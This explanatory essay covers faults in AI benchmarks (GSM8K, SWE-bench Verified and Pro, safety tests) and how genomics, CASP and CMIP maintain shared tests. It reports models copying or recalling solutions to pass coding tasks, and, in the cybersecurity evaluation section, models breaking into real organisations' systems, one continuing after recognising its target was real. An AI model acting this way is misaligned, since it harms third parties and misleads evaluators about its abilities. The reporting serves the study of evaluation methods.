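In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in widely used benchmarks. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars. The scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimals. In a Thai exam, scanning software had apparently misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

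AIR-Bench, a safety test, contains an error that hides failures. One prompt invites a stereotype by asking for a character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better. Someone reading only the scores would think these models had avoided the stereotype, when they had misunderstood the slang.

### How SWE-bench marks a solution

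SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its problems are faults that developers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the original complaint and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass every test in two hidden sets. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and the second checks that everything else still works.

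The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it works. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with this fault. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained after this review.

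One problem is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and it calls tests wide if they check for things not requested in the description. In one case, the developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

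### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems. It chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% |
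| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

The first three rows add up to 82 problems, or 59.4% of those audited. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. The other 362 problems weren't audited, so we know only that at least 82 of the 500 (16.4%) are flawed. A random sample of the 362 would narrow this down. If engineers checked 60 and found no faults, the rule of three would put the rate among the 362 below about 5%, or 18 problems, and the rate for the whole benchmark between 16% and 20%.

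Choosing problems that a model fails also makes it hard to find tests that are too weak. o3 would probably have passed a test that accepts incomplete fixes, so the problem would not have entered the audit.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and competes with other developers on its scores. The audit criticises OpenAI's own earlier work, which makes the result more believable, and outsiders can check the worked examples against the public code. But an audit that started from the failures of another company's models would have covered a different set of problems.

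### Passing a nearly impossible task

If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty tests could in principle have caused most of the remaining failures. But some models had passed tasks that they shouldn't have been able to pass, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and OpenAI judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

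OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. GPT-5 could see the fix and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that the three models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score.

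Unfair tests lower a score and memorised fixes raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel out and leave a plausible total. Repairing only the tests could then make the score less accurate, because they would no longer offset the inflation from memorised fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%).

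Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of the whole public set. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. In a LessWrong discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor reports auditing the full set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures also include tasks whose main fault is a weak test. Without those tasks, the figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the contributor's range. The contributor published no method, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

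The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. A team that relied on agents alone might miss many of the tests that are too weak to reveal failures.

The best result on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That top score means 587 passes, but the agents' review found 200 tasks broken, which leaves only 531, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests can explain about 30 of these. For the others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or found it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

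### Finding suspect items from response patterns

Having five engineers read every task is expensive, and a benchmark may contain thousands. Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which items people should read first. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the test measures about its ability. This leads to the Rasch model, in which the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is:

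*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*))

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *zⱼ* is the item's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer each item correctly, so no item should correlate negatively with the total score or with the other items. An item that does may be faulty. The table shows invented results for five models on three items.

| Model's total score | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
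|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 80% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 70% | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 60% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 50% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Correlation with total | 0.87 | −0.87 | Undefined |

Item 2 is suspect, perhaps because its answer key contains a common mistake that only the weaker models make. No correlation can be computed for item 3, because every model gave the same result. It might have an impossible test, like the one that requires `get_annotation`, and this method would not flag it. Someone has to read the items that every model fails, and a few of those that every model passes.

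For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues ranked the items by their average correlation with all the other items, and human reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), overstates this result by giving 84% as the figure for all nine.

Judging the precision also requires knowing how common faults are. About 30% of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, nearly all because of scoring errors like the one with "$7.00", so a random sample of 50 might have included about 15 faulty ones. Even a high precision doesn't mean the method finds most of the faults. On GSM8K, different statistics flagged different questions, and none found every fault. Correcting the faults can still change model rankings a lot. Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from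 third-lowest to second place.

Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. The airline has only two models, so it can't use the method.

The method has a deeper problem on diagnostic benchmarks, where it can flag valid questions as faulty. If several otherwise excellent models shared Model B's weakness, the bereavement questions would correlate negatively with the total score even though they had revealed a real failure. The exceptions in HANS could be flagged for the same reason. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can arise when a test measures several abilities. It would be safer to calculate the correlations within each condition and never to delete an item because of a correlation alone.

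### A register of ways a benchmark can mislead

Builders can also try to prevent faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a register based on the documentation of 26 benchmarks. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and 196 precautions. The entries fall under five headings: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

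Each entry has a severity between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1, as if the problem were certain to occur. Precautions reduce one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the fall in risk (severity × likelihood). For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, which makes it easier to tune a model to the test. This problem has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense that anyone can run freely, earns none for this problem.

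All 26 benchmarks had significant risks under at least one heading. The scores rest on expert estimates, which can differ. When five of the paper's authors separately scored BBQ, the bias test, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two raters, was 0.53.

A high score means that the builders took many precautions, but the benchmark may still have many faults. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which was a sensible precaution, yet at least 82 flawed problems got through. Some precautions also conflict with diagnosis. A limit on runs, for example, would prevent an investigator from running the same items many times with small changes, which is necessary for finding a cause. The register is probably more useful to builders as a list of things to consider than as a score to maximise.

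### Faults in the audit

The software that checks a benchmark can be faulty too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited five safety benchmarks using two models with about 7 billion parameters. They altered the test items and checked whether the scores changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. Their paper, *Auditing the Audit*, records the errors in their own audit and sorts them into five kinds.

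| Error | What happened | What a reader might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A change had no effect on the prompt | The scorer ignored new answer labels on every item in two benchmarks | The model is not sensitive to labels |
| The program couldn't read the answers | It read 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model knows very little |
| The scorer broke the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, it counted the stereotyped sentence as correct, giving a score of 99% | The model is almost free of bias |
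| The uncertainty was wrong | The calculation treated the original and altered versions of an item as unrelated | The effect is more or less certain than it really is |
| The measure did not suit the test | It rewarded large changes in score on BBQ, where a fair model's answers should stay the same | A fair model looks like a broken benchmark |

Li and colleagues had checked whether the new labels reached the prompt, and nearly all seemed to, but they had checked a different part of the program from the one the scorer used.

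They also introduced a new error while repairing an old one. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, looked for two particular words among the 50 that the model considered most likely to come next. Usually neither word was among them, so the scorer gave the same default answer and the measured effect of formatting was exactly zero. They noticed the error only because they looked at the raw probabilities.

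This small case study can't show how common such errors are. It also concerns audits that alter test items, so its findings may not apply to audits like OpenAI's, in which engineers read the tasks. Its practical lesson is that each repair needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and that someone has to look at individual results afterwards.

### One environment, several developers

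Irregular is a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment. Meta described a similar incident, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

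Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents its customers disclosed came from a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain. Anthropic's account involves three scenarios, so the name can't explain every incident, though the open internet connection might. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, an omission criticised in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and all four came from the same supplier's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

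The models had good reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, although someone who read only the transcripts might conclude that they ignore the limits of a test. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of the model. But the company is judging its own product, and one of its models continued after recognising that its target was real, which the open connection doesn't fully explain.

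OpenAI's statement also covers a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the internet access was intentional but the instructions did not specify how the agents could use it. The fault in this case was an ambiguous task, which closing the connection would not have fixed.

The Irregular cases also show a limit of repeating tests across laboratories. If three developers use the same supplier and get the same surprising result, they may all be seeing the same fault. To find out, at least one of them has to repeat the test in an environment that somebody else built.

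Reading transcripts is a slow way to find such a fault. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An engineer who tried to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have found the connection at once. Irregular now recommends checking environments before each run, because after a test is built, anyone can register a domain that matches a name invented for it.

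### A repair procedure

Suppose a customer-service manager tells the airline that the answer key for one bereavement question is out of date. The airline could handle the report in seven steps:

1. Report: the manager records the question, the benchmark version and a transcript showing the fault. A named person has to reply. The contributor who audited SWE-bench Pro says that the maintainers never did.
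2. Reproduce: someone else scores a correct answer, a correct answer in different words and a subtly wrong one. The scorer should accept the first two and reject the third. For an agent test, this person also checks that the tools, files and network match the description.
3. Decide: several reviewers choose separately whether to correct the question, remove it or keep it, without knowing which model would benefit.
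4. Version: the airline gives the corrected benchmark a new number, keeps the old one available and states the version next to every result.
5. Rescore: it applies the correction to all earlier results, not only those of the model that prompted the complaint.
6. Publish: it describes what was wrong, how someone found it, which results it affected and by how much. Li and colleagues also ask whether the fault arose during an earlier repair, and which faults remain.
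7. Retire: it withdraws questions, or the whole benchmark, when correction can't make the results meaningful.

If only the answer key or the scorer has changed, the airline can rescore saved transcripts. If the prompt, tools or environment has changed, it has to run the models again, because they might behave differently under the new conditions. If an old model is no longer available and can't be rerun, its result should be reported only for the old version of the benchmark.

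Suppose the reviewers find that ten of the 50 bereavement keys reflect an old policy. These are the invented results after correction, with one answer per question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement failures, version 1.0 | 10 | 40 |
| Failures that become passes | 2 | 9 |
| Passes that become failures | 6 | 1 |
| Bereavement failures, version 1.1 | 14 | 32 |
| Total passed out of 200, version 1.1 | 156 | 168 |

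The two models tied at 160 under version 1.0, but Model B leads by 12 with the corrected answer keys. Model B still fails 64% of the bereavement questions, so it does have a weakness there, though a smaller one than version 1.0 suggested. Model A had been giving the old policy's answers, which the outdated keys marked correct. An engineer might check whether Model A's instructions contain the old policy.

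The reviewers should also read a random sample of answers that passed. If they look only at failures, they will keep removing false failures and leave false passes in place, so scores will tend to rise with every revision.

Contamination is harder to repair, because a model trained on a solution can still reproduce it after the test is corrected. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of both contamination and the faulty tests. A laboratory can still use a contaminated benchmark to check whether a harness update changes a frozen model's results, but it needs new problems to measure what new models can do. Fixing tests and writing new problems takes continuing work. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the *Fantastic Bugs* paper, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers are often reluctant to commit to it.

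## What genomics, protein prediction and climate science have shared

Genomics, protein prediction and climate science have each kept shared tests going for more than a decade. Genomics laboratories test DNA samples whose contents others have already worked out. Protein scientists predict the shapes of proteins before anyone publishes them, and climate scientists run the same experiments on their own models. The tests differ mainly because the fields differ in how much they know about the correct answers. Genomics laboratories already have most of the answers for their samples, protein scientists get theirs soon after making predictions, and the answers about the climate of 2100 will come too late to help.

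### Genome in a Bottle

A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA in fragments. Software maps each fragment to its place on a reference genome (a standard human sequence) and lists the variants, the positions where the person's DNA differs from the reference. By the early 2010s, researchers knew that different machines and programs could produce different lists for the same person, and laboratories had no way to tell which list was right. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which NIST hosts, set out to provide genomes whose correct variant lists were known.

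The consortium shares DNA as well as data. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes seven genomes, six of which come from two families of father, mother and son. For five of the seven, NIST supplies DNA from a single large batch of cells, so every laboratory tests the same material. A laboratory can check its own accuracy by sequencing the DNA and comparing its variants with the consortium's list to find which ones it missed or reported wrongly. Public software does the comparison and can split the errors by type and by the kind of DNA around them, as in *Semi-automated assembly of high-quality diploid human reference genomes*.

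No sequencing method was accurate enough to supply the answers alone. Zook, Chapman and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating sequencing datasets to form highly confident SNP and indel genotype calls*, built the first list from 14 datasets, using five sequencing technologies, seven mapping programs and three programs that identify variants. When methods disagree, the consortium's experts look for signs that a method is unreliable at that position and trust the others. They don't use a majority vote because several methods can share a weakness. If every method might be wrong, or if the methods disagree and none shows signs of error, the consortium excludes the region. Another project, Platinum Genomes, kept only variants on which all its programs agreed. According to *Genomic variant benchmark*, this biased it towards the easy parts of the genome.

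Families provide an independent check, because a child's variants should come from the parents. In one family, Wagner and colleagues found that 2,502 of about 5 million variants (0.05%) broke this rule. More than half of these could have been new mutations, and all 20 they inspected looked real. They excluded the rest as probable errors.

The early lists left out difficult regions because they relied mostly on short fragments. If the genome contains two nearly identical stretches, software can't tell which one a short fragment came from. *PMS2*, a gene involved in repairing DNA, has a near-copy. Version 3.3.2 of the benchmark covered only 26% of the gene in the consortium's main sample, HG002. Version 4.2.1 added longer fragments and covers 86%. These gaps affect patients. *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing* reports that in one large study, one in seven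 disease-causing variants were difficult to detect with short fragments.

Suppose the covered regions contain 1,000 true variants, and a laboratory reports 980, of which 950 are correct. Its recall, the share of true variants it found, is 950/1,000, or 95%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 950/980, or about 97%. Neither figure covers the excluded regions. If those contain another 100 variants and the laboratory finds 40, its recall over the whole genome is 990/1,100, or 90%.

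Wagner and colleagues measured this effect by comparing one set of short-fragment results with both versions of the benchmark. The figures are for single-letter DNA changes in HG002.

| | Version 3.3.2 | Version 4.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference genome covered, without the sex chromosomes | 85% | 92% |
| Variants missed | 1,960 | 16,615 |
| Missed variants in duplicated or hard-to-map regions | 1,381 | 15,220 |

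Both versions list more than 3 million such variants, so recall falls only from about 99.9% to 99.5%. The breakdown is far more useful to someone trying to improve the software, because it shows that over 90% of the misses on the new version are in one kind of region. The size of the increase in misses depends on how low-confidence calls are counted. These figures count them as found, which gives the eightfold increase in the table. If the laboratory discards them, misses rise by only about 64%, from about 112,000 to 184,000.

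Excluding too few regions also caused problems, because errors in a benchmark can make a better technology score worse. When researchers compared results from a newer technology, which reads very long DNA fragments, with version 3.3.2, many appeared to be false positives. But 74% of these were in regions that version 4.2.1 excludes because nobody could establish the right answer there.

In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of variants with the sequence itself. They reconstructed both of HG002's copies of the genome, one from each parent, and found no detectable errors in 99.4% of the total length. By then, the best methods were scoring close to 0.999 out of 1 on the older benchmark, which seemed to leave little to improve. But when they checked an earlier reconstruction of HG002's genome against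 the new sequence, they found 66,544 errors, of which only 30,505 were in regions that even an updated list of variants could assess.

Genomics researchers developed new reference genomes to handle the most variable regions, but tested them with benchmarks based on an old reference that is least reliable in those regions. Because of this circular dependency, the benchmarks couldn't show whether the new references had succeeded.

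NIST can publish every answer for HG002 without changing the DNA in the next vial. A benchmark for new AI models can't stay public in the same way, because the models may be trained on its answers. This difference matters less for reference models, which are more like vials of DNA, because publishing the faults planted in a frozen model doesn't change the model. But in both genomics and AI, people who build detection methods can tune them to a few well-known samples.

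AI benchmarks can adopt these fields' habit of stating where the answers are reliable. If the airline's reviewers can't agree on the right answer to eight of the 50 bereavement questions, they should list those eight with the reasons and limit their conclusions to the other 42. Deleting the eight without a record would hide a gap, perhaps in the cases where Model B does worst.

The consortium's release rule could also work for AI. Before a new version of the benchmark is released, outside experts run their own methods against a draft and inspect a random sample of the apparent errors. At least half must be the method's errors rather than the benchmark's. For a draft of the current version, experts inspected 915 apparent errors from 13 sets of results and found that the benchmark was right in 93% of them. This figure is more convincing because many of the experts had produced the results themselves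 and so had an incentive to blame the benchmark.

A benchmark that meets this rule can stop meeting it as systems improve, even if the benchmark itself doesn't change. Suppose 1% of its answer keys are wrong, so correct answers to those items are marked as failures. A system that truly fails 9% of the items will appear to fail 10%, and nine in ten of those failures will be real. A better system that truly fails only 0.5% will appear to fail 1.5%, and two-thirds of those failures will come from the wrong answer keys.

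### CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out that shape by experiment can be slow, so scientists have long tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, they have tested their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

Laboratories that have determined a structure but not yet published it give the details to CASP's organisers, who release only the sequence. Participants send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structure. The assessors don't know who made each prediction, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains that CASP's centre runs the standard calculations, which leaves the assessors more time to analyse the results.

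In CASP16, the 2024 round, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. The main score for a single protein is the average of the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the experimental position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 50, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 81.25.

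CASP divides its targets into categories, which makes it easier to see what the methods can't do.

| Category in 2024 | What the best predictions achieved | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, agreement about as close as experimental error allows | Mostly large proteins |
| Protein complexes | A typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between proteins | Antibodies attached to their targets |
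| RNA | Standard pairings between bases mostly right | Nearly all targets without a known relative |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of one program's predictions within roughly 1 ångström | Predicting how strongly the molecule binds |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate new shapes for one target out of ten | Nearly everything else |

Within a category, targets are much harder to predict when the public archive holds no structure of a related molecule to use as a template. An average over all RNA targets would hide how badly the methods do without one. Such comparisons can also provide evidence against a suspected cause of failure. In recent rounds, predictions for proteins embedded in cell membranes were as accurate as those for other proteins, although researchers had suggested that membrane proteins were harder to predict. That evidence is limited, since the last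 three rounds included only 15 membrane units.

CASP sometimes finds out why predictions fail by releasing information in stages. In 2024, participants predicted binding strength poorly. To test whether wrong structures were the cause, the organisers gave them the experimental structures and asked again. The predictions didn't improve, so better structures alone wouldn't have solved the problem. An AI evaluator could run the same kind of test on an agent that finds a document and then answers a question about it. If the agent still fails when the evaluator supplies the right document, the search wasn't the only problem.

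CASP also ranks the groups. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes ranking and finding weak areas as parts of the same assessment, so competition and diagnosis can coexist and even help each other. On single proteins, the top-ranked entry was Yang-Server, an automated system that did slightly better than AlphaFold3, the latest version of Google DeepMind's program. The breakdown shows that Yang-Server led largely because it had fewer very poor predictions. A competitor who knows this would work on the worst cases instead of perfecting the good ones.

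When many groups compete, assessors can also distinguish a weakness in one method from a problem that nobody can solve. Most methods failed on many small-molecule targets, but for nearly every target at least one group predicted the molecule's position accurately. For RNA without a template, almost everyone failed. The small-molecule result needs some caution, because the best of many predictions may be right by luck, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which prediction is best.

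Using new targets in each round keeps the answers secret but makes rounds hard to compare. Predictions of complexes seemed to improve slightly between 2022 and 2024, but the assessor thinks the targets may have been somewhat easier. Running an older program on the new targets helps with the comparison, and CASP16 included a server that runs AlphaFold2. The choice of targets can also make the methods look better than they are. The small-molecule targets came from drug companies refining known compounds, and the archive already held similar structures. Performance drops sharply on new kinds of complexes.

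The experimental structures aren't perfect either. For three targets in 2024, predictions helped an assessor suggest possible corrections to the experimenters' structures. Once methods are this accurate, a small disagreement between a prediction and an experimental structure may be due to an error in either one.

Predicted protein structures can be checked against the structures that are eventually observed, but many AI tests have no such outcome to check against. Whether Model B was wrong to promise a discount, for example, depends on the airline's policy and on how people read it. Someone also has to produce the test items. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* thanks 56 laboratories for sharing work in progress from their own research, but AI testers rarely get test items this way for free.

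In some AI tests, models can still make predictions before the answers exist. The airline could give Model B newly arrived bereavement claims while its staff decide the same claims without seeing the model's answers. Nobody could have trained the model on decisions that didn't exist. Staff make mistakes, so two of them should decide each claim separately, and the airline should set aside any claims they disagree on. The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

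### CMIP

A climate model is a program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run the same experiments with their own models. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) sets out the rules for the sixth phase. To take part, a centre must run four baseline experiments and a simulation of the recent past, document its model in a common format and share the results in a public archive. Any researcher can analyse the archive, and CMIP has no panel of judges.

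| Experiment | What the centre does | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean | Supplies the real sea temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 2014 | Errors that begin in the atmosphere or on land |
| Control | Holds conditions at those of 1850 for at least 500 years | Natural variation and drift |
| Sudden increase | Quadruples carbon dioxide at once and runs for 150 years | How much the model eventually warms |
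| Gradual increase | Raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 150 years | How quickly it warms |
| Historical | Applies the estimated changes in gases, volcanoes, land use and the sun since 1850 | How well it reproduces the observed past |

The first experiment helps researchers locate the source of an error by replacing a model's simulated ocean with real sea temperatures. Suppose a model produces too much rain over India. If it still does so with the real temperatures, the atmosphere or land component must be at least partly responsible. If the excess disappears, the ocean component or its link to the atmosphere is the more likely source. Since every centre runs the same experiment, researchers can also see whether the error is specific to one model or common to most of them.

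The control run lets researchers separate the effect of extra carbon dioxide from a model's own drift. A model may warm slightly even when nothing changes, because its ocean hasn't fully settled. If the control warms by 0.2°C over 150 years and the run with extra carbon dioxide warms by 4.2°C over the same period, the gas accounts for about 4°C. CMIP therefore requires the control to cover the full length of any experiment that researchers compare with it.

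In earlier phases, centres used the same concentrations of carbon dioxide, but the energy this traps, known as the radiative forcing, depends on how each model handles radiation. Suppose one model warms by 4°C under a forcing of 8 watts per square metre and another by 3°C under a forcing of 6. The first looks more sensitive, but both warm by 0.5°C for each watt per square metre. In the fifth phase, nobody had measured the forcing carefully in every model, so researchers often struggled to explain why the models differed. The institutes that tested AI agents had a similar problem with sampling temperature, because the same settings affected two models very differently.

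CMIP's success also burdened the modelling centres. Many couldn't run all the proposed experiments, and some complained that they were timing model development to suit CMIP's schedule. The sixth phase required only a small set of experiments, which centres mostly ran anyway while developing a model. Everything else was optional, including about 190 experiments from 17 specialised projects. An AI benchmark with a short core test and optional modules could avoid the same problem.

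### Agreement between related models

Climate models that agree are not always independent evidence, because centres often copy parts of one another's code. For example, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmosphere component as the HadGEM3 models, according to *ClimateSet* (2023). *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) reconstructs the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. The version published in 2023 identifies 12 main families whose members tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties, as Stanley (2023) reports in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*.

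Kuma and colleagues cite an estimate by Pennell and Reichler that 24 models from an earlier phase carried about as much information as eight independent ones. A simple formula shows how little similarity this takes. If the errors of *n* models vary equally and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. For 24 models to count as eight, *r* needs to be only 2/23, or about 0.09. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than 12. Pennell and Reichler used a different method, based on similarities between the models' errors, and real models are not all equally related, so the formula is only a rough guide.

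Several versions of one model make the problem worse. *ClimateSet* notes that some models in its collection have up to 97 runs and others only one, so an unweighted average would mostly reflect a few models. In the sixth phase, several models warmed much more than other evidence suggested, and some of them contributed multiple runs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stopped using a simple average of models to estimate how sensitive the climate is and instead combined several kinds of evidence.

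Shared code can also weaken a test on new models. If researchers find the same pattern in two successive phases but the centres kept most of their code, the second result partly repeats the first. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) raises this problem but adds that many centres had recently rewritten their treatment of clouds, which makes the sixth phase a more independent test of findings that depend on clouds.

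Similar results don't prove that models share code, since independent groups may both have got the physics right. Giving each family equal weight also has a drawback. Other centres may have copied a component because it was the best available. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting by code or family partly explained why the last two phases gave different average sensitivities. It is probably best to report both averages and check whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

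In both climate science and AI, a good result on a known test may come from tuning. Climate scientists adjust their models to match past observations, and two errors can cancel out and produce a good match. Kuma and colleagues warn that such a model may not predict future changes well. Research centres don't usually tune climate models for sales, but an AI company can profit from a high score, which gives it an added reason to choose which results to publish. CMIP can let centres run their own experiments and send in the output, but AI testers need someone independent to repeat at least some of the runs, as the government institutes have begun to do.

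The warning about shared code applies even more strongly to AI. Many models are built from a few base models, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Developers also use much of the same training text, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. If three models give the same wrong answer about a bereavement discount, they may all have learned it from one web page. A panel of three language models used as judges may likewise be little better than a single judge if they come from the same family. A shared benchmark should therefore record each model's base model, main training data and any model it learned from. An analyst can then keep one model from each family and check whether the failure still appears. If the developers of commercial models don't disclose this information, nobody can tell how many of those models are independent.

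## Deciding who holds, runs and retires the instruments

Suppose the airline and nine competitors want to pool their customer-service questions into one shared benchmark. Several AI companies hope to sell them models, and some would gladly help pay for the benchmark. The airlines need to agree on rules before any model is scored, because a company that does badly will look for faults in the rules.

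| Decision | What can go wrong | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A sponsor gets early access or a say in the results | Publish each funder's contribution and access before the first result |
| Who owns the items | The owner withdraws them or trains a model on them | Give them to a holder that doesn't sell models |
| Who sees the items | Developers train on them, or nobody outside finds the mistakes | Publish some, seal the others and let outside reviewers read a sample |
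| Who runs the tests | A developer chooses favourable settings | The holder runs every test, or repeats a sample |
| Who may publish | A developer suppresses a bad result | Agree on publication before anyone sees the score |
| How to appeal errors | Only companies that lost points complain | Reviewers decide without knowing which model would gain |
| When to retire a test | A popular test outlives its usefulness | Set limits in advance for errors, contamination and scores near the maximum |

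The hardest decision is who can see the test items, because a rule that keeps developers from training on them also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

### Sealed and open test data

Sealed test data are items that an independent holder keeps from model developers. NIST uses them in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme launched in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), a data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the models on the data and scores them all the same way. An airline that contributed its bereavement questions would learn how leading models handle them without building its own test harness. A developer would get a result on questions its model couldn't have trained on.

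AITE still ranks models, though, on a published leaderboard that gives each model's name, score and uncertainty. NIST offers developers a comparison with their rivals as a reason to take part, but a company that expects to do badly can stay away. The scores are also of limited use for diagnosis, because developers can't read the sealed items their models failed. The holder could partly make up for this by reporting failure rates for each condition. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results on its few tasks may not carry over to new data. The programme began with three tasks and results for a single model, so it is too early to judge how it works with many competing developers.

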